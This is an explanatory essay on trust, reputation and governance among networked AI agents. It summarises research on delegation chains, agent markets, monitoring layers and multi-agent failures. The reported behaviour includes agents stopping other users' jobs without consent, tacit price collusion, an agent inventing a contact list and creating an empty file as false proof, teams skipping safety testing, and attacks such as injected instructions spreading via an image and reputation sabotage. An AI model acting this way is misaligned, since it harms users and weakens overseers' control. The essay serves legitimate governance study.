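# Trust and Reputation in Networks of AI Agents: From Controlling One Agent to Governing an Agent Economy

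## From controlling one agent to governing many

AI agents working for different people and firms use trust and reputation systems to decide whether to deal with one another. The need for these systems is recent, but the idea of a network of software agents is old. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) trace the idea through three decades of research. They argue that early versions stalled mainly because individual agents could not do enough to make anyone adopt the elaborate standards written for them. Large language models now let agents do useful work across the web, and some of that work brings them into contact with agents their owners know nothing about.

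An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, spending money or dealing with others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a typical agent as running in a cycle in which a language model plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. The software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a web search or a purchase order, and returns the outcome as new text. Because the agent can change its approach when something fails, nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

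An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which someone takes on a job but has aims of their own, and withholds information or cuts corners to serve them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though an agent may still pursue a badly specified goal or exploit a loophole in it. They expect the situation to change when agents act for many principals with unknown objectives. An agent from another company may be a poor choice to hire precisely because it serves its own principal faithfully.

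A delegation chain forms when a principal instructs an agent, which hires another agent, which may hire another. Tomašev and colleagues worry that instructions travel down such a chain too readily. Current models mostly comply with any request that does not trip a safety filter, so a small misreading near the top can pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is a private threshold that a would-be hirer sets for a particular task. They also describe trust as the hirer's degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended. The two descriptions are roughly compatible, since the hirer forms a belief, largely from the record, and relies on the agent if that belief meets the threshold.

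Suppose a translation agent has satisfied its customers in 980 of its last 1,000 jobs. A shop might hire it for product descriptions, where a mistake means an awkward sentence, while a law firm refuses it for a contract. Both have read the same record correctly. The record may also overstate the agent's ability, since an agent can build a good history by accepting only easy, low-risk work. If all 1,000 jobs were product descriptions, the law firm has learned very little about how well the agent translates contracts.

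### How an owner governs one agent

Some of the ordinary methods apply before the agent does any work. Developers train the underlying model to follow instructions and refuse certain harmful requests. The developer or the owner then tests the agent, preferably on tasks close to the real ones, and retests it as things change. Training and testing both rely on somebody knowing which model is running and how the owner has set up the agent. A good result applies to the version tested, and a new model or an extra tool can make it out of date.

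Limited permissions reduce the damage a mistake can do. The owner gives the agent access only to the files, accounts and money that the job requires. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but for sensitive systems they want access that lasts only as long as the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. All of this assumes that one party issues the permissions and can withdraw them.

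Monitoring means recording what the agent does and having a person or another program read the record. The simplest log covers only results. A fuller log also includes each tool call and the model's written reasoning, which is useful evidence even though it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Monitoring depends on having one log that covers the whole job.

An owner can also require the software to get human approval before it makes a payment or does something else that is hard to undo. The person approving needs the authority to refuse and enough information and time to judge the request. Reid and colleagues describe how this safeguard weakens in practice as reviewers come to over-trust the output, tire of the requests and approve them by reflex.

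As a last resort, the owner shuts the agent down, revokes its credentials and reverses whatever actions can be reversed. This works only if one party can reach everything the agent has started.

Reid and colleagues caution that governing even a single agent is hard and remains an unsolved problem. The methods at least have a sound basis when the agent has one known owner, one log and one party able to stop it. The owner can then usually find out what happened and prevent it from happening again.

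### Four stages

Deployments differ in how many of those conditions still hold. They can be grouped into four stages: one agent with one owner, a team of agents with one owner, agents with different owners on one platform, and strangers dealing with each other on an open network. The order is for explanation and is not a forecast that businesses will move through the stages, since examples of all four already coexist.

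The later three stages correspond to Reid and colleagues' tiers, which are defined by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. When they consulted companies in 2026, they found most activity near the beginning of the range. Firms were running internal assistants whose output people could check, and narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. A firm can choose to deploy agents at a later stage, but it can also reach one without noticing. For example, if a customer uses their own agent to argue with the firm's refund agent, the firm no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

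Everything in the previous section applies as described when one owner runs one agent. A shop with a single bookkeeping agent can look up what the agent did last Tuesday and turn it off.

When the same owner runs a team of agents, each agent holds only its own share of the messages and reasoning, and no single log covers the whole job unless the owner builds one. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action and hand-off, and giving each running copy of an agent a separate identity, because identical copies cannot otherwise be told apart afterwards. Even a complete log may not identify a culprit, since several steps that were each reasonable can together cause harm. The owner can still stop the team but must take more care than before, because if a supervising agent shuts down and the signal does not reach the helpers it launched, they keep running with nobody in charge. Testing each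 agent individually is also less useful, because groups of agents fail in ways that their members do not fail alone.

Agents from different firms that meet on one platform, such as a marketplace or a freight exchange, have no single owner. The platform's operator can set common rules, check identities, keep a shared record and expel a participant, but no firm can inspect another firm's agent or logs. A common message format doesn't ensure that agents interpret a message the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent an order with three fields: coffee, 03-07-2026, 18. The buyer wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July.

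The ability to stop an agent is also less useful on a platform, because stopping it does not undo a deal with someone else. In another of their examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company could reverse the deal if both agents were its own, but here another firm may already be shipping the goods, and the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

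An open network also has no platform operator. An agent may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, whether an attacker has taken that agent over, or even whether the other party is an agent at all. No one keeps a common log or has the power to remove a bad participant. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. They see two ways to operate under that assumption. An owner can restrict the agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty can do little with it, but this also removes much of the agent's usefulness. Or the agent can take part in voluntary arrangements, such as identity services, reputation systems and shared lists of tools, though these were still largely immature in 2026.

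A record of past conduct therefore matters most among strangers, where someone hiring has little else to go on. It is also easiest to abuse there, because evidence about a stranger builds up only over repeated dealings, and a patient cheat can behave well in many small deals and then cheat on a large one.

### The shopkeeper's order

A shopkeeper who sells kitchenware asks a purchasing agent to stock up for the winter. The purchasing agent hires a research agent, which belongs to another company, to find out what is selling. The research agent buys a table of sales figures from a third agent, whose owner neither the shopkeeper nor the research company knows. The figures falsely show strong demand for a kettle that hardly anyone wants. The research agent puts the kettle at the top of its report, and the purchasing agent orders 400 of them.

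The shopkeeper could see the order and the report behind it, and could have insisted on approving the order first. That might not have helped, because the quantity and the reason for it would both have looked plausible. The purchasing agent could see the report and perhaps the name of a source, but it had no contract with the data seller, and the research company may well have preferred not to disclose its suppliers. The research agent had the table and was in the best position to compare it with other figures or reject it, though it could not observe how the seller had produced it. The data seller's owner could have known where the numbers came from, but had no reason to know that they would lead to an order for kettles.

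For chains like this one, Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation. The research agent would check the data seller's work, sign a summary of what it found and pass that up the chain. The purchasing agent would then supervise the research agent's checking instead of the data seller. This is more practical than having every agent monitor every other agent, but it depends on what the research agent checks. If it confirmed only that the table arrived on time and in the right format, its signature would be genuine even though the figures were false.

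The power to stop things is just as scattered. The shopkeeper can halt the purchasing agent, and can perhaps withdraw the order if the kettle supplier has not yet acted on it. Neither step touches the data seller, which can sell the same table to someone else a minute later. The research company can stop buying from that seller, and that protects only its own customers. (Who pays for the kettles is a separate question, for contracts and the law.)

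A shopkeeper who owned all three agents could trace the kettle figure to its source and shut down the whole chain. On a shared platform, the operator could match the complaint to the sale and suspend the seller. On an open network, the next buyer learns of the false table only if somebody records what happened in a place where that buyer will look. The record must also be attached to a persistent identity, meaning a name or key that stays with the same agent or owner and is hard to replace. Otherwise the seller can return under a new name.

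### Why a common protocol does not settle whom to trust

The agents in the story need a shared way to exchange requests, and two open standards now provide much of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives AI applications a uniform way to connect to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent find another, hand it a task and track its progress without access to the other agent's inner workings. The purchasing agent might hire the research agent through A2A, and the research agent might then query a database through MCP.

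The Model Context Protocol and A2A have both spread widely. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits in their July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ghumare (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers.

Even if every message in the shopkeeper's chain had complied with both standards, the sales figures would have been no more accurate. An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a file written by the agent's operator that gives its name, its skills and how to reach it. A digital signature lets a reader detect whether anyone has altered the card since, but as Ghumare points out, the reader must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the signature. The card lists each skill's name, tags and examples but gives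 no evidence of how well the agent performs. A2A also has no standard registry for looking up agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that A2A's design suits coordination better than dealings with adversaries, because a hirer's software would accept a task marked as complete without further verification.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar limit. Its July 2026 version tightened how a client confirms which server issued its credentials, but this change concerns access, not the quality of the information the client receives. Tomašev and colleagues find no native mechanism in MCP for reputation or trust. The Model Context Protocol specification requires users' explicit consent before an application shares their data or invokes a tool, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce this and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application.

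## Experiments in which groups of agents behave worse than one agent

An owner who has tested an agent thoroughly still knows little about how several copies of it will behave together. The clearest evidence comes from teams whose agents share an owner, a model and goals, so none has a reason to cheat. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared such teams with single agents on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the standard team for the software tasks, a project manager gave each of eight coding agents one part of the job, and the coding agents could not message each other.

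One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case meant a death. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which target to miss, and the researchers judged the team's decision against the single agent's.

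With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The teams' programs saved money because they sent more sick people home.

The second software task did not fit the pattern of stronger models making worse teams. The agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. On safety, Mythos Preview teams scored only 3 points lower than single agents, while teams running the other four models scored 12 to 17 points lower. An owner therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different job.

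The results were milder when teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals. The ten requests ranged from cutting a hospital's costs to getting around sanctions, and another Claude model scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly below single agents. There were some gaps with Opus 4.7 and smaller differences with the other models.

### Diffusion of responsibility

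When many people witness an emergency, each may leave it to the others to help. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the agents' transcripts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript from the sepsis task and mark whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Claude also marked agents that passed the repair to someone else or argued that no repair was needed, and it had to support every mark with a quotation.

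Teams of Mythos Preview agents ran the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repair reduced this difference to about 4 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

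That figure is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned which runs used a team, but not which runs included testing or repair. Something else could have affected both whether a run included them and how it scored. On the recommender, the same calculation explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the recommender result poorly, although it explains the sepsis result well.

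Two changes to the team helped most when the researchers combined them, and either alone gave uneven results. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. This restored the testing and repair that the ordinary team neglected. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The specification hardly changed how often anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder's choices more cautious. Together, the changes brought the sepsis teams up to the single-agent standard. On the recommender, they brought teams close to that standard with every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points short.

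A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models, but not reliably elsewhere. Coders could use it to raise a problem, but nobody had a duty to solve it. Groups still behaved worse than a single agent when agents reviewed each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could only approve one part or send it back, which may be why faults in the combined program still got through. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole also failed on the sepsis task.

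### One agent for each user

An owner who runs the whole team can easily appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that serve different users and draw on a resource those users share. It compared one coordinator acting for all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

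The scenarios came from four settings. In the first, researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In the second, programmers needed their fixes merged into shared code before a release. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, so somebody had to rebook a routine patient for another time. In the last, friends or colleagues placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one of them had a special request.

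| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team with messages, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

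In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages almost never honoured it. On the token budget, these teams achieved 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Some of the causes were mundane. In the token budget task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time because it checked out too early. Paliskara and colleagues changed the software to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they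 were rerun without it.

Separate agents do not always do worse than a single coordinator. With firmer instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 clinic teams rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's original score. Opus 5 clinic agents also did better when they could not message each other and relied on the shared patient notes. The coordinator had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once, which competing companies would rarely allow.

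### Why restraint may not pay

Separate users also have separate incentives. In one of the token scenarios, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. In a smaller, invented example, two researchers, A and B, each have an important job worth 15 points and a minor job worth 9, and their shared budget is enough to finish two jobs overnight. The system divides the budget equally among all running jobs, and a job that is two-thirds finished earns two-thirds of its points.

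| | B's agent runs one job | B's agent runs both |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent runs one job** | A gets 15, B gets 15 | A gets 10, B gets 16 |
| **A's agent runs both** | A gets 16, B gets 10 | A gets 12, B gets 12 |

If B's agent runs only the important job, A's agent gets 16 points by running both of its jobs and 15 by running only the important one. If B's agent runs both, A's agent gets 12 by running both and 10 by running only the important one. Running both jobs is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each serve their own user faithfully therefore get 12 points each, when they could have had 15. A coordinator working for both users would run the two important jobs and leave the others for another night.

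This incentive explains only part of what happened in the experiments. GPT and Qwen agents often did take from others, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 agents never interfered, but their teams still reached only 30% of the possible value.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

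*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals and whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should be competing. The sepsis teams are an example of miscoordination, and the two researchers with their token budget are an example of conflict. Conflict in this sense requires only that the agents miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none, so it can occur without hostility.

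Agents can fail to coordinate when they follow conventions that are each good but incompatible. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. When they put the two together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

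Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete and all saw the same record of past results. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this improvement. The different numbers seem to have let otherwise identical agents split between the options, though a third model made the same choice whatever the numbers were.

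The standard mechanism for conflict is overuse of a common resource. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models of the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent takes too much, the others may take more too before the resource runs out.

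Agents can collude without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two shops buy a lamp for $10 and sell it for $14, and 100 customers an hour divide evenly between them. Each shop earns $200 an hour. If one cuts its price to $13, it gets all the customers and earns $300 an hour until the other shop's software matches the cut, after which each earns $150. If matching takes an hour, the first shop earns $100 extra once and then $50 less every hour afterward. Pricing software that learns by trial and error will learn that cuts don't pay. It may also learn that the other shop follows when it raises its price, so both prices can rise without either owner having asked for it.

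Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose roughly 36% after adoption in markets with two or three stations, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Hammond and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which put the rise at 28% in two-station markets. Higher margins do not show exactly what the software learned. The software was also much simpler than a language model, but agents built on language models have since reached high prices in simulated markets.

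### How an error passes from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together when their goals don't conflict, because one agent's output is another's input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 100 news articles eight times in a row in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, they checked whether the text still correctly answered ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. If the loss was even, each rewrite preserved roughly 94% of what was still correct, which would seem acceptable for a single step.

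Some errors become more convincing as agents pass them on. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent four days looking for it, more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

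A second agent's opinion is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. One study that Reid and colleagues cite compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Three agents that agree may therefore be little more reliable than one, especially if they run on the same model. Mixing models helps, but the AI Village group already included models from two companies.

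An attacker can also exploit the connections between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through the ordinary exchanges of a network of up to a million agents. In *Trustworthy Agent Network*, Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that aligning individual agents cannot address cascading failures of this general kind and that designers must build trust into the network from the start.

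### Four governance practices under stress

Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder once agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. This is difficult when firms hold separate parts of the record or when no single step was at fault. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms sign their parts of the record and link them through a shared identity system, though a firm could still sign a false account.

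Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts with a mandate from its principal. Suppose an agent that is not allowed to issue refunds asks another agent to issue one, and the second agent complies because it assumes somebody approved the request. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. The remedy is to check the authority behind each sensitive action when it happens, and to pass on narrower permissions at every hand-off.

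Oversight requires people who can follow what the agents are doing and step in. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the reviewers' queue to see how many they catch. But when the agents belong to different companies, even an attentive reviewer may miss a problem because they see only their own company's agent. For example, a shop can read its pricing agent's entire log and find nothing odd, since the suspicious pattern appears only when someone compares the prices of all the shops.

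Evaluation means establishing, before and during deployment, that a system is fit for its purpose. The sepsis results show why the test must cover the whole team. A firm cannot put another company's agents into its own test environment without that company's help, so it must either arrange joint tests or build stand-ins that may not behave like the real agents.

### Which failures reputation could address

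Reputation works best against misconduct that others can observe and trace to one agent, when that agent will want to deal with them again. It could work well for the token budget if the two researchers share it every night. A's agent gains 1 point tonight by running both jobs. But if B's agent sees this in the record and stops holding back, A's agent gets 12 points instead of 15 on every later night. A record could similarly discourage an agent from stopping other users' jobs or lying about its own needs. Reid and colleagues list reputation among the controls for deceptive bargaining, provided that an agent cannot shed its history by taking a new identity. Keeping the record accurate is a separate problem.

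Individual ratings would help much less with the sepsis team, because all eight coders could complete their assigned parts and earn excellent ratings even though the finished program sent home patients who would die. With a rating for the whole team, the next customer would at least be warned, but the owner still wouldn't know what to change. An individual record of safety failures becomes informative only once the team has a safety lead who is responsible for them.

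The two driving models could each have a spotless record in their own country and still block an ambulance when they meet. Colluding shops may describe their lamps accurately, deliver them on time and collect good reviews from customers who don't know they overpaid. A public history could even help the shops collude, since a seller can expect a rival that has always matched its price rises to match the next one.

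A cascade among agents with good records is the hardest case for a reputation system. A publisher choosing eight agents to rewrite the news articles could see that each preserves about 94% of the facts it receives and reasonably hire them all. Someone using the final article to answer questions would still get more than four in ten wrong. The good records might make matters worse, because an agent has less reason to check text from a trusted source. Somebody would have to compare the final article with the original to catch the errors.

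## Google DeepMind's plan for governed agent markets, and its rivals

Ratings of individual agents miss many failures that arise between agents, so a market that relies on reputation also needs other controls. Three papers by Google DeepMind researchers, published between September 2025 and February 2026, set out a broad plan for combining these controls. The papers report no experiments, so the plan has to be judged on its reasoning and on evidence from other sources.

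### An economy nobody planned

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy is intentional if somebody designed it, for instance for safe experiments, and emergent if it grew as people adopted agents for their own reasons. Its boundary is permeable if events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa, and impermeable if they do not. Most real boundaries would fall in between.

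A contest in which agents trade with play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. A million shopping assistants that pay with their owners' bank cards form an emergent economy with almost no boundary. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that "sandbox" in the second case is just another name for agents taking part in the human economy, but they keep the word as a reminder that other arrangements are possible.

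They expect something close to the shopping assistants unless somebody changes course. Companies are already deploying agents, and standards such as A2A let those agents deal with each other before anyone has designed a market for them. A boundary is also hard to add later, because no single actor controls it. Suppose one online marketplace makes agents use a special currency and checks every exchange into dollars. A shop that finds this slow can sell through another marketplace. The careful marketplace then loses business, while the economy as a whole is hardly better insulated. No marketplace gains by building a boundary alone, even though all of them might prefer a common one.

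A crash in a permeable agent economy would spread to people's savings, whereas a crash among agents trading play money would harm nobody. Many researchers blame automated trading for the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes, and that software was far simpler than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about inequality. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and small advantages add up when assistants negotiate thousands of times a day.

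One of their remedies gives every user the same budget in an agent currency, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If two people want the same holiday apartment, one assistant can pay the other to give way, and the other can spend the payment on something its user cares about more. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency. But a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same budget, and people without agents are left out.

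A separate currency would also provide some insulation, since regulators could watch the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", so regulators could not close those points altogether.

### Patchwork AGI and four layers of defence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build it as a single system and can test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a different route, "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone. One divides up the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts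 the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

Their case rests partly on gaps in what single agents can do. In December 2025 they could cite evidence that most models managed only software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. By November 2026 the evaluator METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks. An agent with fewer gaps has less need for other agents' skills. The rest of their case is economic and has held up better. They argue that the most powerful model costs too much for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper specialists, which then have to be combined.

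A network of agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing, either gradually or suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. Their safeguards do not depend on this hypothesis, because agents well short of general intelligence can already collude or fail to coordinate.

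They arrange the safeguards in four layers, on the principle that no single measure will be enough.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules and incentives for every deal | Verified identity, reputation, stakes, circuit breakers, taxes |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for entering and staying | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, alignment of each agent |
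| Monitoring and oversight | Find new kinds of failure while agents trade | Real-time risk tracking, simulated attacks, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Bring in authority from outside the market | Liability law, insurance, standards, limits on concentrated power |

### One purchase under the proposed rules

In the shopkeeper's story, a research agent bought false sales figures from a stranger's agent, and the shopkeeper's agent ordered 400 unwanted kettles. The same purchase shows how the market rules would work together. (The amounts and job counts here are illustrative.)

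The data seller's owner would have to register before the agent could trade. A central directory would link the agent's cryptographic key to the owner's verified legal identity, and any agent the seller created would be linked to the same identity. The seller would also register a role, and the market's software would give it only the access that role requires.

The research agent would then check the seller's record. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest building it from verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that one party signs and another holds. A marketplace might certify that the seller had completed 300 sales of retail data. As with a signed agent card, the research agent would still have to decide whether to trust the signer. The market could also reserve important jobs for agents above a certain reputation, which would exclude a newcomer.

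Suppose the seller qualifies and the table costs $50. The research agent pays the money into a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that holds it in escrow until the job is done. The seller deposits a $500 stake. A simple program cannot check whether the figures are true, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate AI judge to assess the work. The judge might compare the figures with sales from a sample of shops. If it finds that the seller acted maliciously or negligently, the contract withholds the payment, and the stake goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. The market can then revoke the seller's credentials and review its earlier sales.

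Taxes address harm to agents outside a transaction. Suppose the seller fills a shared database with near-copies of its tables, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for a submission that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, which adds the cost of harm done to others to the price. The researchers also consider a tiny tax on every interaction. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 100-message negotiation would cost 10 cents, while sending a million messages to probe for weaknesses would cost $1,000.

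A circuit breaker would limit the damage if the false table reached many buyers. If kettle orders jumped from 200 an hour to 20,000, the market could automatically slow the fastest agents or raise their transaction costs. In a worse case, it could pause all nonessential trading while people investigated.

Nearly everything in this sequence depends on the AI judge. If the judge accepts the false table, the contract pays the seller, returns its stake and improves its record. Even if the judge rejects the table, the seller's $500 stake would not pay for 400 kettles.

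*Intelligent AI Delegation* adds a way to dispute the result. The buyer could challenge the work within a set period by posting a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide. If the error were found later, the seller's reputation would still fall, but the buyer could no longer claim the stake. Each agent would answer to whoever hired it, so the claim for the kettles would pass up the chain one contract at a time. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority.

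### Authority that grows with the record

The February 2026 paper also uses reputation to decide how much freedom an agent gets once hired. Under this system of graduated authority, an agent with a weak record works under mandatory oversight and a cap on each transaction, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. For example, a market might let a new purchasing agent spend up to $100 at a time with human approval, then raise the limit to $5,000 without approval after 500 successful jobs. The hirer then has less checking to do, and the agent's owner has a valuable record to protect.

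Tomašev and colleagues warn about agents padding their records with easy jobs, and this arrangement makes such padding more dangerous. In the example, 500 orders of printer paper would earn an agent the authority to spend $5,000 on servers. If the owner made even a dollar on each order, the owner would profit while the agent gained that authority.

They propose replacing the single score with credentials for particular kinds of work, such as translating legal documents. An agent's record on paper orders would no longer count toward its reputation for buying servers, though it could still build that reputation by choosing the easiest server orders. They also propose rating how an agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety procedures. That would help with an agent that gets good results by dangerous means, though its written reasoning is imperfect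 evidence.

If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its active permissions down the delegation chain. This is a sensible response to a hijacked agent, but the same paper lists a threat called reputation sabotage, in which a customer reports false failures to drive out a competitor. A burst of false complaints could therefore stop an honest agent in the middle of a job. Slowing changes in reputation would make this attack harder, but would leave a hijacked agent with its permissions for longer.

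### Insulation against usefulness

*Distributional AGI Safety* first calls for an agent market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues then relax this requirement, because the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world. But any channel that lets an agent order goods or move money can also carry a mistake or an attack, which they call the leakage problem. They settle for a permeable sandbox in which the operators define, monitor and control every channel.

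They want people to approve payments, code and outside messages before these take effect, but they concede that there may be too many to check. A market with 10,000 transactions an hour, each taking two minutes to check, would need more than 330 people checking at any moment. It could have them check only large transactions, but many small ones can also cause harm.

Tomašev and colleagues advise starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. This would produce useful evidence, but it does not solve the collective problem described in *Virtual Agent Economies*. An open market can grow while the controlled one is being tested, and few businesses have a reason of their own to wait. The researchers also mention that governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. The plan probably needs a rule like this, because without one the agents most in need of supervision can trade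 elsewhere.

### The price of safety checks

Suppose a careful agent spends 10 cents a job on safety checks and charges $1.10, while a careless one skips them and charges $1. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will choose the cheaper agent, and the careful one must drop its checks or leave the market, a problem economists call adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues hope safety certificates will let careful agents charge more.

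A certificate helps when buyers trust it and a missing check would hurt them, but much less when it would hurt strangers. A buyer whose agent clutters a shared database or slightly raises the risk of a crash has no selfish reason to pay the extra 10 cents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore adds "safety floors", compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. Tomašev and colleagues also want a guaranteed minimum of reliability for everyone, because thorough checking could otherwise become a luxury. Floors are the better answer to adverse selection, but they need an authority that can detect and punish skipped checks. They also make the gated market more expensive, which gives agents another reason to trade outside it.

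### Layers that fail together

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the four layers would provide a sufficiently robust defence if their failures were largely uncorrelated. This is a large assumption. If each layer independently missed one harmful action in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if 2% of harmful actions exploited a weakness that every layer shares, at least 200 in 10,000 would get through.

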